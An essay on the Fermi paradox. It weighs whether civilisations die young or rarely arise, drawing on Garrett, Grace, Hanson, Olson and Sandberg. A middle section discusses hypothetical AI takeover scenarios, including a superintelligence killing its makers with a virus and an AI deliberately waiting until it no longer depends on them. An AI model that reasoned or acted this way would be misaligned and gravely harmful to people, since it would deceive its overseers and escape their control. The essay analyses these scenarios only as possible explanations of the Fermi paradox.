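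Relics like that would let us infer much more from the silence. If we could rule out any billion-year relic in the Galaxy today, at most about 30 such relics could ever have appeared, and no more than about three in a million of those ten million civilisations could have left one. But Balbi and Ćirković count anything as detectable if its light is reaching us, however faint. They suggest that our Voyager probes could last for millions or even billions of years, yet nobody around another star could see them.

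Very large structures would be visible from much farther away, and Balbi and Ćirković mention an abandoned Dyson sphere as a possible relic. The astrophysicist Brian Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, found that most would not last. The satellites that make up such a sphere have to steer to avoid one another. Once the steering fails and their orbits begin to cross, they collide, and each collision produces fragments that destroy more satellites. The time before a typical satellite is hit is roughly

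collision time ≈ orbital period / fraction of the star covered

A swarm that completely surrounds a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance has a collision time of less than a year, and fragments from the collisions could destroy the rest of the swarm within days. A much sparser swarm of about 340 Earth-sized sheets, which pass in front of the star as a signal, has a collision time of about a million years.

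Builders could place the satellites in orbits that never cross. But the gravity of a planet like Jupiter would disturb many of those orbits in a few hundred thousand years, and sunlight would also slowly push satellites off course. Lacki found that some swarms might last far longer, such as cold swarms far from their star and swarms around single stars without planets. If we ever find an abandoned swarm, it will probably be one of these.

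Other relics take too long for a short-lived civilisation to make. A civilisation could fuel nuclear fusion with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, from its oceans. Catling, Krissansen-Totton and Robinson (2024), in *Potential technosignature from anomalously low deuterium/hydrogen (D/H) in planetary water*, calculated that at about ten times the power humanity may use next century, this would lower an Earth-like ocean's deuterium below any known natural level in a few hundred million years. An ocean a few per cent as large would take one to ten million years. The water would stay depleted for aeons after the civilisation had gone. But in 200 years at the same power, a civilisation would use only about a millionth of the deuterium in an Earth-like ocean.

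If any civilisation sent probes here before it died, their remains could survive for millions of years on the Moon or in interplanetary space, where there is no weather. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, calculates that the Rubin Observatory could spot sunlight glinting off a drifting mirror of 100 square centimetres as far away as the Sun. A mirror facing in a random direction would be visible in only about one in 200,000 snapshots of the whole sky, so finding one would take many mirrors or many snapshots. Lacki also suggests that starlight would blow the finest dust from ruined swarms out into the Galaxy, and that a few grains might have settled in lunar soil, though nobody has identified any.

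### An earlier industry on Earth

We have examined the Earth far more closely than any other planet, so it makes a useful test of how well traces survive. Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, asked whether geologists could tell if another species had built an industrial civilisation here many millions of years ago. (The name comes from intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*.)

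In "The Silurian Hypothesis" (2018), Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank concluded that we would be unlikely to find objects or fossilised bodies from a civilisation that existed more than about four million years ago. Towns and cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface today, and geologists can reach only a tiny part of the surfaces that existed that long ago. Fossils are also rare. Collectors have found only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaur skeletons from all the dinosaurs that ever lived, so the record could easily miss a species that had existed for only as long as ours.

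Chemical traces would be more widespread. Our industry will probably leave a layer a few centimetres thick in ocean sediment, with unusual carbon, extra metals and signs of rapid warming. But natural events have left very similar layers. About 56 million years ago, a large release of carbon warmed the Earth by 5–7°C, and nearly all the changes geologists have found from that time go in the same direction as today's. Present changes seem much faster, but geologists often cannot date ancient changes precisely enough to tell whether they took a few centuries or a few thousand years.

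Some products of industry would be harder to mistake for something natural. Plastics might survive in sediment for a very long time, although nobody knows how long. A large nuclear war would leave plutonium-244, which has a half-life of about 80 million years and no known natural source except exploding stars. The war could therefore remain detectable in the ground for hundreds of millions of years, though it would be invisible from space after about ten years.

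Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that an earlier industrial civilisation existed on Earth. They also point out that a civilisation must become less wasteful to last, so a long-lived one might not leave a much thicker geological layer than a short-lived one.

### Which deaths would be silent?

The extinctions hardest to detect from another star would be those that kill the technological species and change little else. A disease that spared other animals would leave signs for about a year, and a species that had too few children might leave none. Even then, an astronomer with a perfect telescope could still find industrial gases in the planet's atmosphere. Most CFCs would be gone within a century or so, but the most stable compounds might last for thousands of years. We would also be unlikely to detect a nuclear war, since we could not see the flash from even the nearest star and have little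 prospect of recognising the aftermath.

Whether we could find traces of a dead civilisation therefore depends more on what it did before it died than on what killed it. Our present telescopes could not detect one that died at our stage of development, whatever the cause, so our failure to find ruins is hardly any evidence against many such civilisations having destroyed themselves. We would have a better chance of finding traces of a civilisation that had built around its star or altered its oceans, or whose machines kept working and spread after it was gone.

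## Could AI destroy its makers and then stay invisible?

Advanced AI is an unusual candidate for a late filter because it might outlive the species it destroys. A virus that kills a technological species leaves nobody to run the factories, but an AI that could do everything its makers did might keep the factories running and eventually build more around other stars. Anyone who blames the silence on AI therefore also has to explain why we see no machines.

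### Garrett's argument

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett argues in five steps that AI may be that filter.

1. Technological civilisations arise elsewhere in the Galaxy. Each develops AI early in its technical history, and later superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds its makers across nearly all intellectual tasks.
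2. AI advances faster than space settlement. Progress in AI depends mainly on computing and data, while settling another planet runs into limits of energy, materials and biology. Garrett thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away, but that a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth may take many decades or even centuries.
3. The same gap opens everywhere, so every civilisation meets the dangers of AI while all its members still live on one planet.
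4. AI then brings down nearly all of them, which limits the detectable lifetime L to between 100 and 200 years.
5. In the Drake equation, the astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year. Optimistic values for life, intelligence and technology multiply to another 0.1. N is therefore about 0.01 × L, or one to two civilisations in the Galaxy at a time.

Garrett describes two ways the fourth step could happen. Before superintelligence, rival groups use AI as a weapon, and it makes decisions so fast that a conflict escalates further than anyone intended, perhaps to a nuclear war that destroys both the species and its AI. After superintelligence, the AI may find its makers a nuisance because they need so much energy and space, and could kill them with an engineered virus.

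The silence is consistent with an N of 1 or 2, since the chance that no other civilisation is active would be 37% or 14%, respectively. Garrett adds that our large radio telescopes see only a small patch of sky at once, so they would probably miss one or two active civilisations.

But Garrett needs a short L only because he chose a high birth rate for civilisations. He acknowledges that biologists suggest far lower values for the last three factors. If they are right, we may not need AI to explain why we see no other civilisations.

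Garrett expects AI to be a key tool in making space settlement possible, so faster progress in AI should also speed up settlement, which makes the race between them less clear-cut. A second planet may not help much either. Garrett hopes that if AI destroyed one settlement, the others would learn from the disaster. That might work against an accident or a war, but a hostile superintelligence could probably reach a neighbouring planet more easily than its makers did.

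Garrett does not discuss what his birth rate implies about the past. One civilisation a century comes to 100 million over 10 billion years. If AI ended nearly all of them, hardly any can have left machines that spread visibly through the Galaxy. For us to expect no such expansion, the chance of a civilisation leaving such machines must be below about one in 100 million.

Yet Garrett writes that a post-biological civilisation, one made of machines, would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He treats the absence of such civilisations as further evidence for a filter that acts within a few centuries. He concludes that the makers and their machine successors both perish, but war is the only mechanism he gives that would destroy both.

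### The expansion objection

Katja Grace had raised this problem in 2010, while finishing a thesis on the Great Filter at the Australian National University. Her post *SIA says AI is no big threat* considers an AI that escapes human control and reshapes the reachable universe for its own goals. If such an AI arose here, our star would have passed the whole Great Filter, because it doesn't matter whether humans or their AI do the expanding. Grace argued that if an earlier civilisation had built one, "our part of the universe would already be optimized".

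Robin Hanson accepted the point in his blog post *Beware future filters*. He expected many readers to name unfriendly AI as the thing most likely to stop us, but argued that a powerful one cannot be a late filter because "we'd see the paperclips out there". The paperclips come from a stock example of an AI that is told to make as many as it can and converts everything within reach into them. Hanson ruled out fast-spreading grey goo for the same reason. His remaining candidates included engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden climate change and a world government that ends growth. All of them seemed unlikely to him, and he still thought most of the filter probably lay in our past.

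The objection has force because machines could spread through the Galaxy quickly. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) cites an estimate that self-copying probes could explore every star in the Galaxy in as little as ten million years. At Garrett's birth rate, only one civilisation in a thousand has arisen that recently, so the rest have had enough time for their machines to reach every star. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a filter that strikes after a civilisation has built self-replicating probes is irrelevant to Fermi's question, because the probes carry on without their makers.

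Grace's argument is not a reason to think AI is safe, because it can be applied in either direction, as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) points out. Someone who believes that most of the filter lies ahead should doubt that an expanding AI is the main danger, while someone confident that it is the main danger should conclude that most of the filter lies behind us and that few civilisations ever reach our stage. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist James Miller concluded from this that convincing evidence for both a late filter and an expanding AI might leave us more hopeful than convincing evidence for only one, because they cannot both be what destroys us.

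Anyone who argues that the Galaxy has many civilisations and that AI usually destroys them must also explain why the AI's machines never spread, or why we cannot see them.

### A war that destroys both

Garrett's war scenario has the advantage of leaving no working machines whose behaviour would need explaining. AI makes the war start sooner or spread faster, but the deaths come from nuclear weapons, so the scenario has the same weaknesses as other explanations based on nuclear war.

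The war also has to come after a civilisation has handed its weapons to AI but before it has machines that could survive without their makers. In a later war, the machines might fare better than the civilisation that built them, since they would not need harvests or breathable air.

Suppose that 99% of civilisations did destroy themselves in that interval. At Garrett's birth rate, a million would still have passed through it.

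### An AI that cannot keep itself running

Killing a species is probably much easier than taking over the work it does. An AI might be able to design a lethal virus decades before robots could mine ore, repair power stations and make new computer chips without its makers' help. If it released the virus during those decades, it would soon lose its electricity and stop. From a distance, the planet would look like any other whose inhabitants had died of disease.

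*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev (2026), gives some idea of how long the gap could be. Ivliev guesses that humanity will take 50 to 200 years to reach the point where machines can maintain and extend an industry beyond their home planet. By his definition, the machines must be able to plan over long periods, build and repair things, use local materials, make at least some critical parts, keep computers running for centuries and launch probes to nearby stars. Surviving on the home planet alone would require less, so the dangerous period might be shorter, but it could still be long.

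This reply seems the best, because it has a physical reason that could apply to any species. But it works much better for accidents and misuse than for a deliberate takeover. An AI that understood its position would have a strong reason to wait until it no longer needed its makers, and after that it could expand. Even if only one civilisation in a million ended with self-sufficient machines in charge, there would have been a hundred such cases in the Galaxy's history.

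Dougan, who attributes the silence to falling birth rates, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He asks why we don't see machines colonising the Galaxy, and argues that machines never become conscious, so they remain tools that stop working when their owners are gone. He also treats the silence as a sign that machines cannot be conscious. But a probe has to navigate, mine and copy itself, and nobody has shown that any of these requires consciousness. The inference from silence also fails if there were never many civilisations to build machines.

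### An AI that stays at home

A superintelligence might be able to expand but not want to. Ivliev discusses a 2026 article by Sergey Popov, which argues that civilisations will hand their most complex decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in settling the Galaxy if the main motives were prestige and romance.

The usual answer is that expansion serves almost any goal, because more resources make the goal easier to achieve. The physicist S. Jay Olson, following Nick Bostrom, makes this argument in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020). Olson adds that staying put is unstable because it requires everybody to agree, while expansion takes only one decision to launch one fast, self-copying spacecraft.

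That second point applies less strongly to an AI that has already destroyed its makers. If a single system controls the planet, there may be nobody left to disagree with it. It might also be wary of making copies that it could not supervise and that could become rivals. The instability is then between civilisations rather than within them, because 100 million separate AIs, built by different species for different purposes, would all have to make the same choice.

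Ivliev argues that even a cautious AI would want backups. Let p be the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V the value it puts on its own survival and knowledge, and c the cost of sending backups elsewhere. Sending them makes sense if

p × V > c

Ivliev estimates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly what humanity uses in two seconds. Launching it would waste some energy, and stopping it at the other end would take more. Because a probe needs so little energy, an AI with only a modest interest in the distant future would have reason to send one. The formula leaves out the danger from rival copies, and it doesn't apply to an AI that wants only to finish some limited task. Ivliev accepts that some civilisations may choose not to send probes, but argues that all of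 them would have to make that choice to explain why we see none.

An AI that really did stay at home, using no more power than we do, would be as easy to miss as a second Earth. If it grew, it might even become harder to recognise. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) models a civilisation whose technology improves exponentially at a rate α. We can detect it only while its technology is between a lowest level, Kmin, and a highest level, Kmax, so the detectable period is

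ln(Kmax / Kmin) / α

If technology doubles every five years, α is about 0.14 a year and a civilisation stays detectable for about a century. For post-biological civilisations with α of 1 or more, the detectable period is less than 20 years. These figures imply that the top of the detectable range is about a million times the bottom, but the exact ratio hardly affects the result because the formula uses its logarithm. L could therefore be as short as Garrett supposes even if no civilisation dies out.

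The model works only if better technology does not mean using more energy. If a civilisation started at humanity's present power use and increased it at the same rate of 0.14 a year, it would match the Sun's whole output in about 220 years. Its waste heat would then be much easier to detect than its radio signals ever were.

### Small, quiet probes

Machines could also spread inconspicuously. Ivliev imagines a civilisation that sends one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe builds two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. They would be small, hibernate for long periods and seldom transmit. They would avoid inhabited worlds and copy themselves only within limits.

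Searches for waste heat from other galaxies would not detect this kind of quiet expansion, and we could easily have missed a dead probe on an asteroid in our own Solar System. So quiet expansion is physically possible, which weakens the claim that a paperclip-making AI would be visible to us.

Ivliev argues that a single old civilisation past his threshold would probably have left something in or near the Solar System. Since we have found nothing, he concludes that none arose close enough to reach us. He places the filter before that threshold, when AI, war or bad government can still stop a civilisation from building an industry in space. His inference from finding nothing seems too confident, because he says himself that searches for artefacts remain underdeveloped and that small inactive ones would be very hard to find.

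Quiet expansion would be hard to keep quiet. In Ivliev's scenario, the civilisation that launches the probes can still shut any of them down. But if a probe 10,000 light years away broke the rules, the civilisation would learn of it 10,000 years later, and its order to stop would take another 10,000 years to arrive. Meanwhile, probes that copied themselves more freely would outnumber those that followed the rules. Ivliev expects AI to prevent this through local audits and built-in limits, but these would have to work in every lineage for billions of years. Some of his motives for restraint also depend on the AI caring about living things, which one would not expect of an AI that had killed its makers.

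Fear might be a more reliable reason for silence than ethics. In *What if post-singularity civilizations expand at the speed of light?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggests that several powers could be colonising the Galaxy at once without knowing which started first. Each of them, even the oldest, would keep extremely quiet in case an older one noticed and destroyed it. But hidden settlers would still need materials and energy, and would have to take them from system after system without leaving a mark that we could recognise.

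### Expansion close to the speed of light

The title of that discussion refers to a different idea. If machines spread at almost the speed of light, the first light from their expansion would reach us only shortly before they did, leaving little time for anyone to see them coming.

If an expansion began 2.5 million light years away, about the distance of the Andromeda galaxy, and moved at half the speed of light, its light would reach us 2.5 million years before the machines. At 99% of the speed of light, we would have only about 25,000 years of warning.

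In *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, Olson (2018) worked out what this means for the universe as a whole by considering all the expansions that could have begun anywhere in space T years ago.

1. We can see one of them only if its light has had time to reach us, so it must have begun within a sphere around us whose radius is the distance light travels in T years.
2. Its machines would already be here if it began within a smaller sphere, whose radius is the distance they travel in T years.
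3. If v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the smaller sphere has v³ times the volume of the larger one.

This is true for every T. So if expansions begin at random places, a fraction v³ of those in our past light cone would already have arrived, and the remaining 1 − v³ would be visible but still on their way. Olson's distance measure allows for the expansion of the universe, so these fractions stay the same. None has visibly arrived, so only the second group could be in our sky.

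He also derived the chance that we would see at least one expansion if a fraction h of the universe were already full:

1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1)

The last column below uses this formula with h at one half.

| Speed of expansion | Share that would have arrived | Share that would be visible | Chance of seeing any if half the universe is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 0.1% | 99.9% | practically 100% |
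| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 99% |
| 90% | 73% | 27% | 23% |
| 99% | 97% | 3% | 2% |

If machines spread at 99% of the speed of light, they could have filled half the universe and we would still probably see no sign of them. Olson calls this an extragalactic Fermi paradox and considers it the default expectation, because he thinks superintelligence is likely to find ways to travel very fast. He assumes that all expanding civilisations travel at nearly the same speed. Engineers are already studying probes that would reach a fifth of the speed of light, and going faster must become much harder somewhere between that speed and light speed, so every civilisation should reach roughly the same practical limit.

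None of this explains why we see no machines in a Galaxy as crowded as Garrett's. Even from the far side of the Galaxy, machines moving at 99% of the speed of light would take no more than about 100,000 years to get here. At one birth per century, only 1,000 of the roughly 100 million civilisations arose in that time. Any fast machines left behind by the rest could have reached us by now.

We could only ever find ourselves in a galaxy that no expansion had overrun, but there would be almost no such galaxies if one civilisation in a million left expanding machines. A galaxy like Garrett's would then have produced about a hundred expansions on average, and the chance that it had none would be less than one in 10⁴³.

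### Grabby aliens

High speeds matter much more between galaxies, where expansions might be common but still too far away to have reached us. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modelled such a universe in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily in all directions, visibly changes the regions it controls, and stops only when it meets another grabby civilisation. The model is the same whether the expanders are living things or machines, and whether or not the machines' makers are still alive.

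The model starts from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. If evolution must complete n hard steps, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time available makes success 64 times more likely. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long, so most civilisations should appear on old planets in the far future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years.

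Grabby civilisations would explain why we are so early. They would eventually fill the universe, and no other civilisation could arise independently in a region they control. Any civilisation that finds its surroundings empty must therefore have appeared before grabby civilisations arrived there.

The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each one from something we can observe.

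- **The number of hard steps.** The timing of major events in Earth's history suggests a power of about 6 for large volumes of space, with a plausible range from 3 to 12.
- **How often grabby civilisations arise.** Humanity might become grabby within ten million years or so, which would make today's date a fair sample of the dates at which such civilisations begin. They argue that the date remains good evidence even if we never expand.
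- **How fast they expand.** Slow expansions would look enormous in our sky, usually much larger than the full Moon. We see none, which counts heavily against speeds below about a third of the speed of light. They conclude that the real speed is more than half.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. They arise in only about one galaxy in a million, and it would take roughly 200 million to two billion years for our descendants to meet one.

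The 40% to 50% figure is inferred from when we appeared, and nobody has observed it. It depends on small, long-lived stars being reasonably hospitable to life. If they are not, we may not be early, and we would not need grabby civilisations to explain when we appeared. The estimate of how fast grabby civilisations expand assumes that we would recognise a region they control. Ivliev objects that an expansion of small, quiet machines could be slower and still escape notice. Hanson and colleagues allow for this, and suggest that astronomers might then look for faint circular borders in the sky.

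If the model is right, our Galaxy is empty because grabby civilisations are rare in any one galaxy, even though they are common in the universe. The model also makes short-lived neighbours unlikely. Hanson and colleagues find that for our Galaxy ever to have had even one other civilisation, ordinary civilisations must outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. For one to be active here now, the ratio must exceed ten million to one, assuming each lasts a million years. The required ratio rises as lifetimes fall, and would be about 50 billion to one with Garrett's upper figure of 200 years.

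That is far stricter than the limit of one in 100 million from our Galaxy alone, because it also counts machines from other galaxies. If civilisations were as common everywhere as Garrett supposes they are here, each of those galaxies would have had millions of chances to launch an expansion. An expansion fast enough to stay hidden from us would also be more likely to have reached us.

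## Is it likelier that civilisations die young or that they rarely arise?

The Galaxy's silence needs no further explanation if civilisations hardly ever arise, but if millions have arisen, nearly all of them must have died or stayed quiet. We would observe the same silence in either case, so which explanation we favour depends largely on how likely we thought each was beforehand.

Bayes' rule shows how much the silence should change our minds. We multiply each hypothesis's prior (the probability we gave it before considering the silence) by the chance of silence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so they add up to one. The priors below are only for illustration.

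| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of silence | Prior × chance | Probability after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations rarely arise | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| They are common but short-lived | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| They are common but quiet | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| They are common, lasting and loud | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The silence rules out common, lasting and loud civilisations, but it hardly separates the other three hypotheses. We began by thinking rarity 1.5 times as likely as short lives, and we end by thinking it 1.9 times as likely. (A likelihood of exactly zero is too strict. If we had a 5% chance of missing even loud civilisations, that hypothesis would keep a probability of about 2%.)

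The figure of 0.8 for short lives is close to the 82% chance of an empty sky when one civilisation arises every 1,000 years and lasts 200. But it assumes that almost none escape early death. Suppose instead that most civilisations die young, but the fraction that escapes and stays visible from then on is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from one in ten to one in ten billion. At that birth rate, ten million civilisations arise in 10 billion years, so the sky is likely to be empty only if the fraction is below about one in ten million. That covers three of the nine orders of magnitude, so the chance of an empty sky drops from 0.8 to about 0.27. If we treat quiet civilisations the same way, since nearly all of them would have to stay quiet, the probability of rarity rises to 74%, and short lives and quiet civilisations fall to 13% each.

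### Why best guesses mislead

People often set a prior by multiplying together their best guesses for the factors in the Drake equation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show what is wrong with this. In the example, the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each factor is that it is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 0.2.

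The best guess for each of the nine factors is 0.1, so their product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of there being none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a few very crowded galaxies pull it up, and the median is only about nine. Multiplying the best guesses does not account for how often several factors are low together.

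Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the real Drake equation in two ways, first by randomly recombining values from dozens of published estimates. The average N was 53 million, but 30% of the combinations gave an N below 1, which they treat as meaning that we are alone in the Galaxy. In 10% of the combinations, N was below 10⁻¹⁰, low enough for us to be alone in the observable universe.

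For the second calculation, they chose a probability distribution for each factor based on what scientists know about it. This raised the chance that we are alone to 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe, before they took the silence into account. They then tried several ways of describing what we have failed to find.

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
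|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No lasting settlement has ever reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

"Alone" here means alone now, so an N below 1 could also describe a Galaxy full of extinct civilisations. If civilisations last at least 100 years on average, as Sandberg and colleagues assume, an N below 10⁻¹⁰ rules that out, because the Galaxy would produce fewer than one civilisation per trillion years.

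They also calculated which factors we should revise because of the silence. The median fraction of suitable planets on which life begins fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence. The median lifetime of civilisations fell by a factor of about two at most. When a product turns out lower than expected, we should lower our estimate most for the factor we knew least about, which they consider to be the origin of life. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

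### How far to trust the priors

Most of this result comes from how uncertain Sandberg and colleagues are about the origin of life. They centre their estimate on one origin per habitable planet but give it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That implies a 41% chance that life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in 100 billion. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, the chance would be 1.4%.

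"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" bases its wide range for how often life begins on three unknowns. The time available for life to begin could vary by about three orders of magnitude, and the volume of suitable chemicals by 20 or more orders of magnitude. The rate at which those chemicals turn into life is much less certain. The paper compares the origin of life to a protein finding its shape by random search, which would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do, but there was no evolution before life began.

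The comparison works only if life had to begin with a large and improbable accident. If chemistry can reach life through many small steps, each reasonably likely, the extremely low rates become much less plausible. Sandberg and colleagues fairly call any such mechanism speculative, but the assumption that none exists is also speculative. They say their conclusion about lifetimes could change if our uncertainty about the past steps shrank below seven orders of magnitude.

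They spread L, the average lifetime of a civilisation, evenly over orders of magnitude from 100 years to ten billion, which gives only a 4% chance that L is less than 200 years. Someone with specific reasons to expect early self-destruction would start with a much higher probability, and the silence would do little to change their mind. The 99.6% figure is also less relevant to self-destruction than it looks, because the settlement formula depends on how many civilisations have arisen and has no term for those that die before they can spread.

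No choice of prior is neutral. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) sets out three for the probability that life begins on a habitable planet. One gives equal weight to all values, one gives equal weight to all orders of magnitude, and one favours values near zero. If the probability must lie between one in a trillion and one, the chance that it exceeds a tenth is 90% under the first prior, 8% under the second, and about one in 100 billion under the third.

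### Were the steps to intelligence hard?

Life appeared on Earth within several hundred million years of the oceans forming. With a prior that gives equal weight to many orders of magnitude, this early start is only weak evidence that life begins easily. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) reports that an earlier, confident version of the argument from this early start relied on a prior that unintentionally favoured its conclusion.

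In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used our late arrival to argue that intelligence is rare. Humans took about half the Sun's lifetime to evolve, although biology and the burning of stars have no obvious connection. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it will appear on only a few lucky planets, and mostly late in their habitable lives. Carter concluded that our evolution included one or two hard steps, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available.

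Hanson illustrated the idea with someone who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The first lock has one dial with ten numbers, the second has two such dials, and so on up to five. The person would succeed in only about one in 10,000 attempts, and the average times in the successful attempts would be as follows.

| Lock | Usual time to open | Average time when all five open within the hour |
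|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Time left over | | 0.24 hours |

In successful attempts, the easy locks take about their usual time, but the hard ones all take about equally long. Someone who saw only those attempts could not tell a ten-hour lock from a 100-hour one. Similarly, we may be able to infer from the dates of major events in evolution which steps were hard, but not how hard they were.

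The habitable time Earth has left gives a rough count of the hard steps. If there are n steps, the average time left after the last one is the whole habitable period divided by n + 1. Earth's habitable period is probably a little over five billion years, with about one billion remaining for complex life, so about four hard steps fit best. Carter got a lower count because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun lasted.

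Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned this into a Bayesian calculation covering four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They gave each transition a constant chance per year of happening once the previous one had. They let the average wait for each range from the time a bacterium takes to divide to 10¹⁹ years, with equal weight on every order of magnitude. They also corrected for the fact that only planets that complete all four transitions have anyone to study the dates.

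Using the dates lowered the model's probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence in time from 18% to 0.03%. The model gave an 89% probability that the chance is below one in 10²⁴, or roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

The dates are strong evidence against very short average waits, because the transitions would otherwise have happened sooner. But any surviving observers would see about the same dates however long the average wait, so the dates can't count against very long waits. The finding that intelligence is extremely rare therefore comes mainly from the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years on the average wait. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that this limit is arbitrary. They calculate that, in a model with three transitions, they would have to lower it to about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that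 a planet like Earth has a better than one in ten chance of producing intelligence. They think it would be unreasonable to rule out longer waits in advance. The result would also reverse under the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that favours hypotheses with more observers.

### Waiting for oxygen

Earth scientists can think of several reasons why humans would have been greatly delayed, according to Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, although Carter said it was hard to think of any. The main reason is the slow rise of oxygen. The air had almost no oxygen for about the first half of Earth's history, and the level did not settle near today's until about 400 million years ago.

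Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's sea-level oxygen to live somewhere permanently. An open fire needs about 88%. An industrial species could therefore have existed only in roughly the last 9% of Earth's history. If so, we appeared fairly soon after the planet became suitable, rather than late.

Mills and colleagues also question whether each of five supposed hard steps happened only once: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. A likely event could look unique for three reasons.

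- **The evidence may have disappeared.** Plants descend from cells that absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out long ago we would probably never have heard of them.
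- **The first arrivals may have kept others out.** Once one group of bacteria could make oxygen from sunlight and water, it may have outcompeted any others that were starting to.
- **Success may have destroyed the starting conditions.** Life probably began in air without oxygen. Later organisms filled the air with oxygen, which would have prevented a second origin.

These arguments weaken the case for hard steps without showing that the steps were easy. Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved Carter's model, and they do not estimate how often intelligence should evolve. They also accept that a planet with a different mass or chemistry might build up enough oxygen too late, or never. Civilisations would then still be rare, but because of geology instead of biology.

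Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of the oxygen explanation by making their last two transitions impossible until conditions were right. Intelligence then looked more likely, but more than 60% of the probability still fell on rates that would give a planet less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing it. That figure follows from the same generous upper limit on waiting times. We can't tell from the dates or the oxygen record whether a step that happened once here would happen on one planet in ten or one in a trillion.

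To learn how likely civilisations are to arise, we would need to know how the evolutionary steps leading to them work. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that two of these steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, were hard for the same reason. The genetic code is useless without machinery to read it, but that machinery is built from instructions in the code, so the two had to develop together. They think symbolic language involved a similar problem. Their models suggest that evolution could easily miss the narrow path to either one and settle into something stable but simpler. They present this as a conjecture, and it does not yet give a probability for either step.

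### Does an empty Galaxy need fine-tuning?

Kipping and Lewis offer a different reason to expect few neighbours. In their formula, the share of places with a civilisation depends only on r, the ratio of the birth rate to the death rate. If r is much greater than one, nearly every place has a civilisation, and if it is much less than one, hardly any do. Only a narrow range of r gives an intermediate share.

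The physicist Edwin Jaynes imagined being handed an unknown chemical and a long row of beakers of water. Before testing any, you should expect the chemical to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. For it to dissolve in about half, the small differences between beakers would have to be just enough to decide whether it dissolved. If we give equal weight to every order of magnitude of r, the Galaxy is likewise probably either almost full of civilisations or almost empty.

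We can see that the galaxy isn't full, so anyone who hopes to find a signal among 10,000 stars needs r to lie between about 1 in 10,000 and 1. Kipping and Lewis see no reason why it should, since it could just as well be 10⁻³⁰. They regard this as a fine-tuning problem for optimists about the search, though they still support searching.

Optimists need civilisations' birth rate to match their death rate, but short lifetimes determine only the death rate. If civilisations last 200 years, an r of 1 in 10,000 would require every star to produce a new one every two million years, whereas Earth took more than four billion years to produce its first.

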